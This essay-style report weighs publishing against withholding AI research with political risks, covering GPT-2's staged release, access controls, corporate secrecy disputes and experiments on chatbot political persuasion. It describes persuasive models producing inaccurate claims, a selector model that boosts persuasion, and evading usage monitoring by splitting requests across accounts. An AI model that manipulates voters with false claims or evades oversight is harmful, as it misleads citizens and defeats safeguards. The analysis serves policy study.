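A discovery that a lab withholds is still available to the lab's executives, to employees with access, and perhaps to a government that asks for it. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) thought many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) and to decide its values. Whittlestone and Ovadya likewise warn that less openness could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over advances in AI.

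The case for publishing a discovery depends partly on who would misuse it. Suppose a lab finds a technique that would let a foreign propagandist run thousands of convincing false personas. If the lab has no interest in propaganda, secrecy keeps the technique from the propagandist and leaves it with people who probably won't use it, though the lab might still be wrong to withhold it.

A technique might let a head of government use obedient AI systems to replace officials who could refuse an illegal order. An outsider, such as a foreign propagandist, could not use it. The people who could already run governments, armies or large AI companies, and some of them may know about it already. Secrecy would then mostly keep it from the judges, legislators, journalists and officials who might object. They could demand limits on the use of AI in the security services only if they knew why the limits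 were necessary. So the case for publication is much stronger for a tool that helps insiders seize power than for one that outsiders would misuse.

Withholding something from the public does not necessarily keep it from the state. The US National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use Mythos while it was still unavailable to most people, according to Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, a Bulgarian article that relays reporting by TIME. The agency may have had good reasons, such as protecting American networks, and nothing in the article suggests a plot against democracy. But the restriction would not have reassured anyone who feared misuse by a security service. An Anthropic spokesperson made a related point about safety, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", in the later dispute over unreleased models.

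Publication doesn't give everyone equal power, however. A method that requires a huge data centre or a government's tax records is useful mainly to people who have those things. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* makes this criticism of companies that release their models for others to download. Outsiders can examine and modify the models if they have the computing power and expertise, but ownership of the most powerful systems stays concentrated. People can still learn from published research what to resist, even when they can't use the discovery themselves.

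A more serious objection is that publication can also inform insiders in other countries. If a lab in a democracy publishes a technique for replacing disobedient officials, it warns the country's citizens, but it may also teach the technique to dictators who had never thought of it. The argument for publication is therefore strongest when the rulers most likely to abuse the technique already have it.

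Bostrom identifies a drawback to warning people about the technique without explaining it. When a lab reveals what its AI can do, a government can see more easily when and where to take control. Publishing the science and code as well leaves less for the government to seize, because everyone else has them too. An ambitious ruler might thus learn from a partial disclosure exactly which company to take over. Bostrom doesn't assume that a government takeover would be bad, and in some cases a company might be the greater danger. But a team that fears its own government can't assume that partial disclosure is safer.

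### Near-term and long-term effects

Bostrom mostly uses "openness" to mean the prompt release of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. In the short term, he expects more openness to spread existing techniques a little faster, since much of the field was already open in 2017. He thinks this would bring broad economic benefits, and concludes that almost any increase in openness is desirable from a near-term perspective. He makes exceptions for some applications, such as code for autonomous weapons, and lists social control among the uses that policymakers should watch.

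In his long-term analysis, he considers whether developers can control AI far more capable than people and whether its owners will use it for the common good. Openness would make the race to build such systems closer, because rivals would have the same algorithms. A developer that needs six extra months to make its system safe can wait if it leads by a year, but if it leads by one month, it may lose the race to someone less careful.

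Openness also makes it less likely that one developer will become powerful enough to monopolise the benefits of AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. But Bostrom notes that openness could help a small group take control, depending on what holds back progress.

When labs keep everything secret, each has to make every discovery itself, so a large lab's advantage grows faster than its size. When everyone shares their ideas, the winner may be whoever adds the last one, and a lab's chance of doing so is roughly proportional to its size. A lab of 1,000 researchers would then be about 100 times as likely to win as a lab of 10, whereas under secrecy it would be 10,000 times as likely if the odds rose with the square of the lab's size. Bostrom gives no formula, so the square is only an illustration. If a new algorithm is the last thing missing, openness therefore improves the chances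 of a tiny group accountable to nobody. But if computing power is the limiting factor, openness favours those who can afford it, including governments and existing elites.

Bostrom tentatively concludes that closer competition would, on balance, make the political problem worse for those who want to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. One reason is that many rival powers might fail to coordinate against a very destructive technology. People who mainly fear dictatorship may weigh this differently, since a world that is easier to coordinate may also be easier to dominate.

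This long-term argument has little to do with most politically dangerous papers. A study of how well AI can unmask anonymous writers won't noticeably change the race to build superhuman AI. Bostrom's near-term analysis is more relevant to such a paper, and it favours openness except where a particular application causes concern.

He also considers whether a developer could be open at first and become secretive once the stakes are high, which would bring the early benefits of openness without the later risks. But if a developer can abandon openness whenever it likes, nobody can rely on its promise to share the most powerful systems. OpenAI's history illustrates the problem. Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* reports that OpenAI began by encouraging its researchers to share their papers and code. In 2023 it published a 98-page report on GPT-4 without disclosing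 the model's size, training data or training method.

### Restraint as a pretext

OpenAI said it left those details out of the GPT-4 report because of "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications" of large models. Both reasons may have been sincere, but readers couldn't tell which one explained which omission. A company could give the same explanation whether it mainly wanted to protect the public or its profits.

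The Montreal AI Ethics Institute warns of "self-interested nondisclosure". A publisher with ties to an AI model's investors could suppress a paper that reveals a risk in the model and call this responsible release, and nobody could hold the publisher liable for censorship. The institute also worries that reviewers could shut marginalised researchers out of the field by exaggerating the dangers of their work. These warnings are more persuasive because the institute itself recommends stricter publication norms and thinks their benefits outweigh the risk of driving some research underground.

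Companies have commercial reasons to withhold research, apart from any concern about safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the lab had made it harder for its scientists to publish (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Nolan (2026) recounts in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the lab had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, to keep competitors from benefiting from them. DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

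Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work that made Google's own models look weak. They said it had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models too, so a wish to look better than its rival can't explain everything. The reported motive for the embargo was competition, which makes this a case of commercial secrecy and not of safety as a pretext. Still, a company that can delay a paper for commercial reasons can easily delay one that embarrasses it and say it is dangerous.

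Competition for staff might limit this kind of secrecy. Bostrom observed that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publications build their reputations. Nolan reports figures from the company Zeki Data that seem consistent with this. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, and Zeki's researchers think the stricter publication rules may have made the lab less attractive. But current and former staff also mentioned money, low morale and the chance to own shares in rival companies. Many of those who left joined Anthropic or OpenAI, which also keep secrets, so the figures are weak evidence that secrecy makes it harder for a lab to hire and keep researchers.

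OpenAI faced a different accusation later in 2025, that it had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. WIRED's report relied on four anonymous sources, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, had left after telling colleagues that his team was torn between rigorous research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". The economist in charge of the team reported to OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. That reporting line is an obvious conflict of interest, though it doesn't prove censorship.

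OpenAI denied the accusation. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic research and that the work helped the public understand benefits and disruptions. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) also quotes an internal message from Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer. Kwon wrote that OpenAI should still talk about hard subjects, but that it was "an actor in the world" as well as a research institution, so people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes.

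Kwon's reasoning resembles the duty to withhold, since both make researchers responsible for the consequences of their work. This reasoning becomes troubling when the research is about the company itself. A finding that AI will eliminate many jobs might alarm people, but voters need it to decide how to respond. OpenAI has since described a programme that brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own work. This could give researchers more independence, but that depends on whether the company will publish results that hurt it.

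A dispute in October 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge such cases. OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after investigating a leak about the internal designs of its models. The three had raised concerns about new designs that could make AI systems harder to understand or control. They denied sharing confidential information and said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. In a statement published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and denied firing them for raising safety concerns.

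Nobody outside the company can easily tell who is right. The design of a new model is a valuable trade secret, and it is also evidence about whether people will be able to supervise the model. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic also excluded model architectures when it agreed to give METR's staff access much like that of its own employees, because it thought this information had a high risk of leaking.

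A decision to withhold research isn't wrong just because the motive is selfish. Anthropic planned eventually to charge the participants in its repair effort five times as much for Mythos as for its previous model, but the software flaws were still dangerous. Outsiders need a way to judge the decision without guessing at the motive. Samuel (2019) argues in *Is openness in AI research always the answer?* that AI researchers have no shared understanding of when possible harm justifies withholding a result, so each falls back on a "personal ethics". Without a common standard, even an honest researcher has trouble proving that she isn't withholding a result for her own benefit.

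The Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposes that publishers keep a public list of the papers they reject as too dangerous, with their reasons, and let researchers appeal. Critics could then look for patterns, such as a publisher that repeatedly rejects papers as dangerous when they embarrass its sponsors. This would help with conferences and journals, but the list would not include papers that companies stop before submission. And if the idea itself is dangerous, an honest entry would reveal it.

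## The view that release should be staged or restricted

Supporters of partial release would have researchers tell the public what they found, then decide separately what else to release, to whom, when and in what form. They think researchers can often avoid hiding a discovery's existence this way, which is the concern behind most objections to secrecy, without handing over something people can use, which is the concern behind most objections to publication.

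Ovadya and Whittlestone expect some people to break any shared agreement to hold back, and to gain an edge over those who keep it. But they think careful release could still prevent much of the harm by slowing the spread of dangerous tools. They also suggest that better procedures could make research more open overall, because organisations already withhold results voluntarily. For example, a lab with no safe way to share a dataset may not share it at all.

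The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil-society groups, takes a similar view. It thinks full openness is probably right in most cases, but that partial release makes misuse harder without ruling it out. Fewer people will have both the means and the will to get around a restriction, and everyone else gains time to prepare.

### Delay

Delaying publication protects people only if someone uses the time to prepare. When a researcher finds a software flaw, a company can usually repair it before the researcher publishes. The Partnership on AI points out that there is often no equivalent company for an AI discovery. For example, a realistic fake video deceives people because of how human vision works, which no company can repair. Researchers could warn the people who build detectors for fake video, but anyone can claim to be one of them,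 and finding the right people might mean announcing the capability the researchers wanted to keep quiet.

Political discoveries differ in whether delaying publication gives someone time to fix the weakness they reveal. If a team finds that automated accounts can slip past one social network's checks, the network can fix the checks, so a delay of a few weeks makes sense. If the team finds a style of argument that changes almost anyone's vote, holding the paper until after an election would protect only that election.

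Delay also fails if competitors don't wait. In one of the Partnership's examples, an organisation holds back a system while it works on safeguards, and a rival uses the time to launch a similar system without any. The researchers who waited may also lose the credit for their discovery, which gives them a reason not to wait next time. The Partnership suggests that researchers who delay publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the paper. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but the researchers can use it later to prove that they had written the paper by that date. This protects their careers but doesn't stop a rival from launching a system without safeguards.

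A team that fixes a release date commits itself to publishing, but the safeguards may not be ready by then. To avoid that risk, the team could instead wait until the safeguards are good enough, but the delay becomes permanent if nobody builds them.

### Redaction

Redaction removes the details a reader would need to repeat the work, and it can be quite precise. The Partnership on AI notes that a team could publish code that trains a model on a single processor but not the code that spreads training over hundreds. The team could also release enough data for others to check its results but too little to train a powerful system.

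Redaction depends on the team guessing correctly which details matter. The Partnership imagines an organisation that carefully analyses the risks and publishes the parts it considers safe, only for a student to rebuild the whole system from them. The missing detail may also appear in somebody else's paper. Redaction can hide mistakes just as full secrecy does, since other researchers can't repeat an experiment without the method.

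It's also unclear whether researchers would comply with a request to redact. In the United States, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises on biological research that people could misuse. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recounts that the board once recommended redacting parts of some research, then reversed its advice after the authors submitted a revised manuscript. As a result, nobody found out whether they would have followed the original advice.

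### Structured access

Developers usually provide structured access by running a system on their own computers. Users send requests over the internet and get back only the output. The developer can check who users are, limit how many requests they send, refuse some requests and close the account of anyone who breaks the rules. Users can't easily remove the safeguards, and the developer can withdraw access later.

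Companies that made synthetic media were already restricting the use of their tools in 2019. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe how Lyrebird, a voice-cloning company, required users to speak particular phrases, which made it harder to clone a politician's voice from recordings of speeches. Synthesia, a synthetic video company, worked only with clients it had vetted closely. Other possible safeguards include a watermark in each output and a central record of every alteration.

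In 2024 OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, its voice-cloning system, without releasing it, partly because of the elections due that year. Such a preview lets a company warn voters and telephone companies that convincing cloned voices are possible, without giving anyone the means to make them. But withholding the system restricts only one supplier, so it gives weak protection if other companies sell something nearly as good.

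Structured access works best when a harmful request looks different from a harmless one. A request to clone a president's voice is easy to recognise. But a lawful campaign and someone running a thousand false personas could both ask for the same friendly letter about taxes, and a developer couldn't tell them apart from the text alone. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the conflation problem, where the same ability, such as holding a convincing conversation, can support people or manipulate them at scale. The developer might notice the thousand personas from the pattern of requests, unless the operator spreads the requests over many accounts or several companies.

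Like secrecy, structured access offers no protection against misuse by the developer or by a government with power over it.

### Vetted access to sensitive data

With vetted access, a researcher applies for a dataset or model, explains what she wants it for, and receives it if the application is approved. She usually has to sign an agreement. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the terms on which the company shared unreleased versions of GPT-2 with outside partners. Partners could use the model only for purposes listed in the agreement, could not pass it on, and had to report on their work every four weeks. They also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds.

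That last term gave OpenAI a veto over research about its own product. Even if a company never uses such a veto, an outside researcher might soften her conclusions for fear of losing access to the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly to remove that fear. Who should run such a board is a separate question.

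According to Ovadya and Whittlestone, researchers often vet people who request their models by looking them up on Google, which gives unreliable results. They suggest that people and organisations could instead pass a single audit to gain access to everything at a given level of risk. This would save much negotiation, but a single mistake would expose many datasets instead of one.

Each extra partner also adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose each partner independently has a 1% chance of leaking the material. With four partners, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. With 50 partners, it is about 39%. A single leak would defeat the restriction, because nobody can recall the copies.

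Some data is too dangerous to share even under a careful vetting scheme. If a study produces a file that matches anonymous critics to their real names, the team should probably delete it when the study ends. Other scientists would then be unable to check the original result, but the team could let them run the system on their own test data under supervision.

### Staged release: the case of GPT-2

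Staged release protects people only if the harm grows with the power of the system and becomes visible before the developer releases the stronger versions. Solaiman notes that serious research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Developers don't always get that long. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers. It planned to later release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

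The best-known staged release is that of GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Crootof's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) recounts that it wrote a coherent nine-paragraph news article when given two sentences about unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and produce abuse and spam automatically. It published a paper and the smallest of the model's four versions, but withheld the larger versions, the training code and important parts of the data. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure".

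The four versions had different numbers of parameters, the values a model learns during training. Larger versions generally wrote more coherent text.

| Month in 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper on the model |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training data and a simple detector of machine-written text |
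| August | 774 million | A first report on the experiment and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential misusers of GPT-2 into three tiers: people with little skill, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups, such as state-backed ones. The team monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no evidence that anyone had misused it. The people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning.

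The team believed that media attention after the launch had caused the discussions, which had declined by mid-May. If so, OpenAI's warning had created a small attention hazard, although nothing seems to have come of it.

The team doing this monitoring acknowledged that it could not easily observe states or sophisticated criminals, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Its failure to find misuse on public forums is therefore little evidence about the people most able to threaten a political system.

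Outside partners tested how convincing GPT-2 was. In a Cornell University study that OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers found the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. In a later survey, people gave the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, while the 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI said the small difference between the top two made it more willing to release the largest.

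That makes sense for a single decision, since the 774-million version was already public. But a developer that only compares each new model with its last release could reach a dangerous one through steps that each looked small. A staged release therefore needs a limit on the total danger as well as on each increase.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that GPT-2 could produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies after further training on extremist texts. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. If a detector were right 95% of the time about both human and machine text, and 10,000 of a social network's million posts were machine-written, it would correctly flag 9,500 of those but also flag 49,500 posts by real people. In August OpenAI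 had estimated that a usable system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

### The students' replication

In August 2019, before OpenAI released its largest model, two master's students at Brown University released their own version. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the two had no previous experience with language models. They adapted the published code of Grover, a similar model from another group, and assembled a substitute for OpenAI's training data. Google provided the computing, worth about $50,000 at commercial prices, through a research programme. On most of the datasets they tried, their model predicted text about as well as the original.

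They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and they had just shown that it wasn't. Since many others could copy it too, they thought it was better to release the model to everyone, including people working on detecting machine-written text.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy of the Technical University of Munich, who also replicated it, had planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Crootof writes that Leahy wanted to help establish norms for responsible release. His restraint had little effect on what the public could get, because the Brown students published their version.

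OpenAI's own publications had made the copying easier. The students worked from its paper and used a text-encoding tool it had released with the smaller versions. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), the dataset they built to replace OpenAI's was still being downloaded nearly 500,000 times a month.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it acknowledged that larger language models had come out since August, but it completed the plan to give other developers an example of a full staged release. By then, holding back the last version would have protected hardly anyone. Copying the models also became much cheaper. Willison (2024) linked to instructions for training the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20, although OpenAI had never withheld that version.

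### What the two sides concluded

OpenAI judged the experiment a success. It reported many beneficial uses and no strong evidence of misuse, and expected staged release and sharing with partners to become a foundation of responsible publication. It claimed less about security. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the process mainly affected people with low or moderate skill, and that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy once OpenAI had described the model and released a smaller version, because motivated people could replicate the full one.

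Critics were more worried about the precedent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, feared that large private labs would come to see withholding as acceptable and that AI research would become an arms race between corporations. It wanted OpenAI to at least give academics full access. It also rejected the comparison with responsible disclosure in computer security, and it had a point, since GPT-2 had no flaw that a vendor could fix during the delay.

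Other researchers defended the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research can make sustainable progress only if researchers consider how people might misuse the models they release. Crootof thought the decision was useful whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous, because it started a discussion and other developers followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, an AI company, limited its release of a chatbot, and AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator that was no larger than models already available.

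The absence of visible misuse of GPT-2 can't settle the dispute. The model may never have been very dangerous, in which case researchers waited nine months for little benefit. Or the delay may have given people time to learn to distrust what they read online, as OpenAI hoped. Somebody may also have misused the model without OpenAI noticing. No similar model came out all at once under the same conditions, so there is nothing to compare the staged release with. The case does show that a company can stage a release without hiding its main finding, and that the restriction becomes nearly useless once someone else publishes an equivalent model.

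### The Partnership on AI's six recommendations

OpenAI made its decisions about GPT-2 largely by itself, and its report asked for shared ways of making them. The Partnership on AI's 2021 paper offered six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

- Individual researchers should report more in their papers, including the purpose of the work, its possible consequences and the computing power it needed. They should also make it normal to discuss those consequences.
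- Research leaders should review possible consequences early in a project, and commend people who identify risks.
- Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers assess how seriously authors have considered the consequences. They should also set up a separate review for papers that may be too dangerous to publish in full.

The separate review protects authors' candour. Peer reviewers judge how well the authors discuss the dangers, and a panel from several disciplines decides what to do about them. The panel might recommend redaction, staged release or limiting the code to vetted people. If the same reviewers did both jobs, authors who described the worst uses of their work would risk rejection, and others would learn to leave those uses out. The Partnership also warns the panel not to rely only on the dangers that authors mention.

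Early review can make later restrictions unnecessary. Suppose a team plans to build a better tool for unmasking anonymous writers. A colleague might suggest measuring how well existing tools work instead, which would warn dissidents without giving anyone a more powerful tool. By the time a finished paper reaches a journal, it is too late to make that change.

Some of the recommendations carry risks. Reviewers can use a figure for computing power to estimate who could repeat the work, but an attacker can use it to work out how much to budget. The Partnership admits that a discussion of misuse could serve as a "roadmap", and suggests that authors submit it for review but redact parts before publication. It also worries that reviewers who complete the process may wrongly believe they have found every danger.

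The Partnership's paper comes closer to covering political harm than the Montréal Declaration's prudence clause, which mentions only public health and safety. The paper's list of research that deserves extra scrutiny includes work whose applications could infringe civil liberties or "otherwise degrade our institutions". But the list sets no threshold, so a conference would still have to decide how much damage to democracy justifies a redaction.

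### Restricted products and withheld findings

By 2026, AI companies were restricting systems far more capable than GPT-2. Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April, and OpenAI later limited access to the most powerful cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. Willison explains that a model that can turn software flaws into working attacks is much more dangerous than one that can only find the flaws. A related model, Fable, is more likely to refuse to build such attacks. A developer can therefore restrict what a model will do as well as who can use it.

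Wittmann and colleagues applied a similar idea to the research data for their 2025 paper in *Science* on AI-designed proteins. They used tiered access, in which different readers can get different amounts of the material. All these cases concern biology or computer security, and none tested whether restricted release can protect a political system.

These restrictions also mostly limit a product or its supporting data rather than withhold a finding. Anthropic told the public what Mythos could do, just as OpenAI had published a paper on GPT-2. Crootof thinks this openness is the best answer to people who suspect safety is a pretext. If researchers explain what a system can do and why they are holding it back, outsiders can compare the danger with the commercial advantage and criticise a weak excuse.

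But limiting a product gives little protection when the finding is all an attacker needs. The Brown students read about GPT-2 and built their own version. Restricting the product works best when the danger comes from an expensive trained model that few people can reproduce. It works much less well for something like Lermen and colleagues' way of unmasking anonymous writers, which runs on language models already available to the public.

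### Persuasion and surveillance

Early access to a persuasion technique helps defenders less than early access to a software flaw. Social networks can remove false accounts, and election authorities can warn voters. Early access would help against a technique that depends on false accounts, but much less against one that works through honest-looking conversation.

Vetting applicants is also harder than it is in biology. A committee can ask whether a biologist works at a real laboratory and needs the data for a recognised purpose. A political party would easily pass the same test, because it is a lawful organisation and persuading voters is its job. The use people fear differs from ordinary campaigning mainly in scale and honesty, which are hard to judge from an application form.

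Any decision about which political parties can use an AI system would affect their competition for power. If a company gave a powerful persuasion system to one party, it would be taking sides. If it gave the system to every party, voters would face manipulation from all of them, and the richest party could probably use it most. Refusing them all is the fairest of these options, but the company would still have the system and might have political interests of its own.

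The same government can be both a legitimate user of a surveillance tool and the main danger. Police may have a good reason to identify an anonymous account that threatens a judge, but they could use the same tool to find a journalist's source. Approving the police once wouldn't be enough, because the government that controls them may change. It would be safer to keep the tool on someone else's computers, require a court order for each search and record every use. A court could then refuse a particular search, which it can't do once the police have their own copy.

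That arrangement depends on independent courts and on a company that can refuse an unlawful demand. A government dismantling democracy would attack both. Structured access could therefore help prevent abuse in a working democracy, but it might fail under such a government, when people would need it most.

Vetted access is easier to defend when applicants want to test protections against a capability rather than use it themselves. Polling researchers could borrow a system that imitates survey respondents to find out whether their checks catch it. A social network could do the same with a system that runs false personas. The vetting would then apply to a particular project, much as OpenAI's agreements listed each partner's approved uses, and applicants would not need a permanent copy of the system.

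Restricting ready-made tools could also stop some freelance propagandists and small extremist groups, who resemble the low- and middle-tier actors that OpenAI expected its staged release to affect. A ruler with a security service belongs to the top tier and can hire people to rebuild a tool from a published paper, so restricting only the tool would probably just slow him down.

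## How much damage AI discoveries could do to democratic institutions

The duty to withhold an AI discovery depends on the factual claim that publishing it can enable grave political harm that a society may be unable to undo. Since 2025, researchers have tested parts of this claim by measuring how far chatbots shift political opinions and how well AI systems pass as people in surveys. No experiment can show whether such systems would end a society's ability to remove its rulers, so the case for the worst outcomes consists of forecasts and arguments about how they might happen.

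### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a model instructed to argue for a particular position. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the models shifted opinions by 9.4 points under average conditions.

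The team also measured what makes a model more persuasive. A lab that found a much stronger persuasion technique would have to decide whether to publish it.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
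| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| A conversation instead of a written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Different training by the developer (two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size) | 3.5 |

Tailoring messages to individuals, the technique that made Cambridge Analytica notorious, added less than half a point. The second model had a more worrying effect. It was trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind, and it raised a small, freely available language model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. A political party or a small propaganda outfit might therefore not need a leading AI company's best model, but it would need records of thousands of conversations and how far each one shifted somebody's opinion. These records are much harder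 to get than the model.

More persuasive models were often less accurate. The team checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. When it told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The team estimated that a model combining all the most effective techniques would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making models persuasive, since telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it significantly more persuasive. If so, a law requiring chatbots to be accurate would improve public debate without making them much less persuasive.

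A month after the first of the three experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies on controversial issues in the United States, in which neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two teams agree that tailoring adds little but disagree about whether conversation helps, perhaps because people are harder to persuade on issues that already divide their country.

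### Voters and candidates

An opinion about a policy is easier to change than a vote for a candidate. Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could shift support for a candidate in experiments that *Nature* published in December 2025. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, an accompanying commentary (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), describes how more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The conversations raised support for the model's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

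The team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, another commentary, more than 5,800 people across the three countries took part in the experiments on candidates, and 500 took part in one on a Massachusetts ballot measure that would have legalised psychedelic drugs. The effect in the ballot measure experiment reached double digits.

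The difference between the candidates and the ballot measure may matter more for democratic institutions than either number. Most Americans had known about Trump for years, but few had probably thought much about psychedelics policy. If unfamiliar questions are easier to influence, a referendum on an obscure constitutional change could be more vulnerable than a presidential election, though nobody has tested persuasion on one. Such a referendum could also do more lasting damage, for example by removing presidential term limits.

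Vargiu and Nai compare these results with a realistic estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But a 2-point change in a rating doesn't mean that 2% of people changed their vote. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 will still vote for Trump. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to a press summary from Nature Asia, and it isn't clear whether the effects would be similar in a real campaign.

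### AI against expert persuaders

If a skilled person could persuade people just as well, an AI system would mainly make persuasion cheaper. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several leading models with five groups of people. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who weren't told whether they were writing to a person or a machine. The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups could win £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues, and the team paid them to research their arguments.

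| Human persuaders | Number of people | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

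The team coached the debaters by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap, but the AI was still more persuasive. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% came to support it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group.

The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters mostly because it wrote more. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the AI had to write short messages at a human pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when a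 persuader gave them false information.

In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking with canvassers from a company that had spent years raising money for the charity raised it by 7 pence. So the AI could change what people did as well as what they said, although the sacrifice was small.

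The effects on opinion mostly faded. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the team asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The team also couldn't detect an effect on new donations after about four and a half months. It had registered its plans for the main experiments in advance, but not for this follow-up. Even so, the drop is too large to dismiss. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but nobody has tested this yet.

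The team released enough data and code to reproduce the results, along with 24 sample conversations, but withheld the other transcripts. The transcripts often contain personal data, and someone could use those labeled with their effects to train a persuasive model. Withholding them was sensible, since training on similar records had made a small model more persuasive in the 2025 experiments.

### From conversations to election results

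In these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot, but a campaign has to find voters who will do it unpaid. Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran the 2025 experiments, called this a critical bottleneck, because the long, information-filled conversations that change minds most are probably also the hardest to get people to have.

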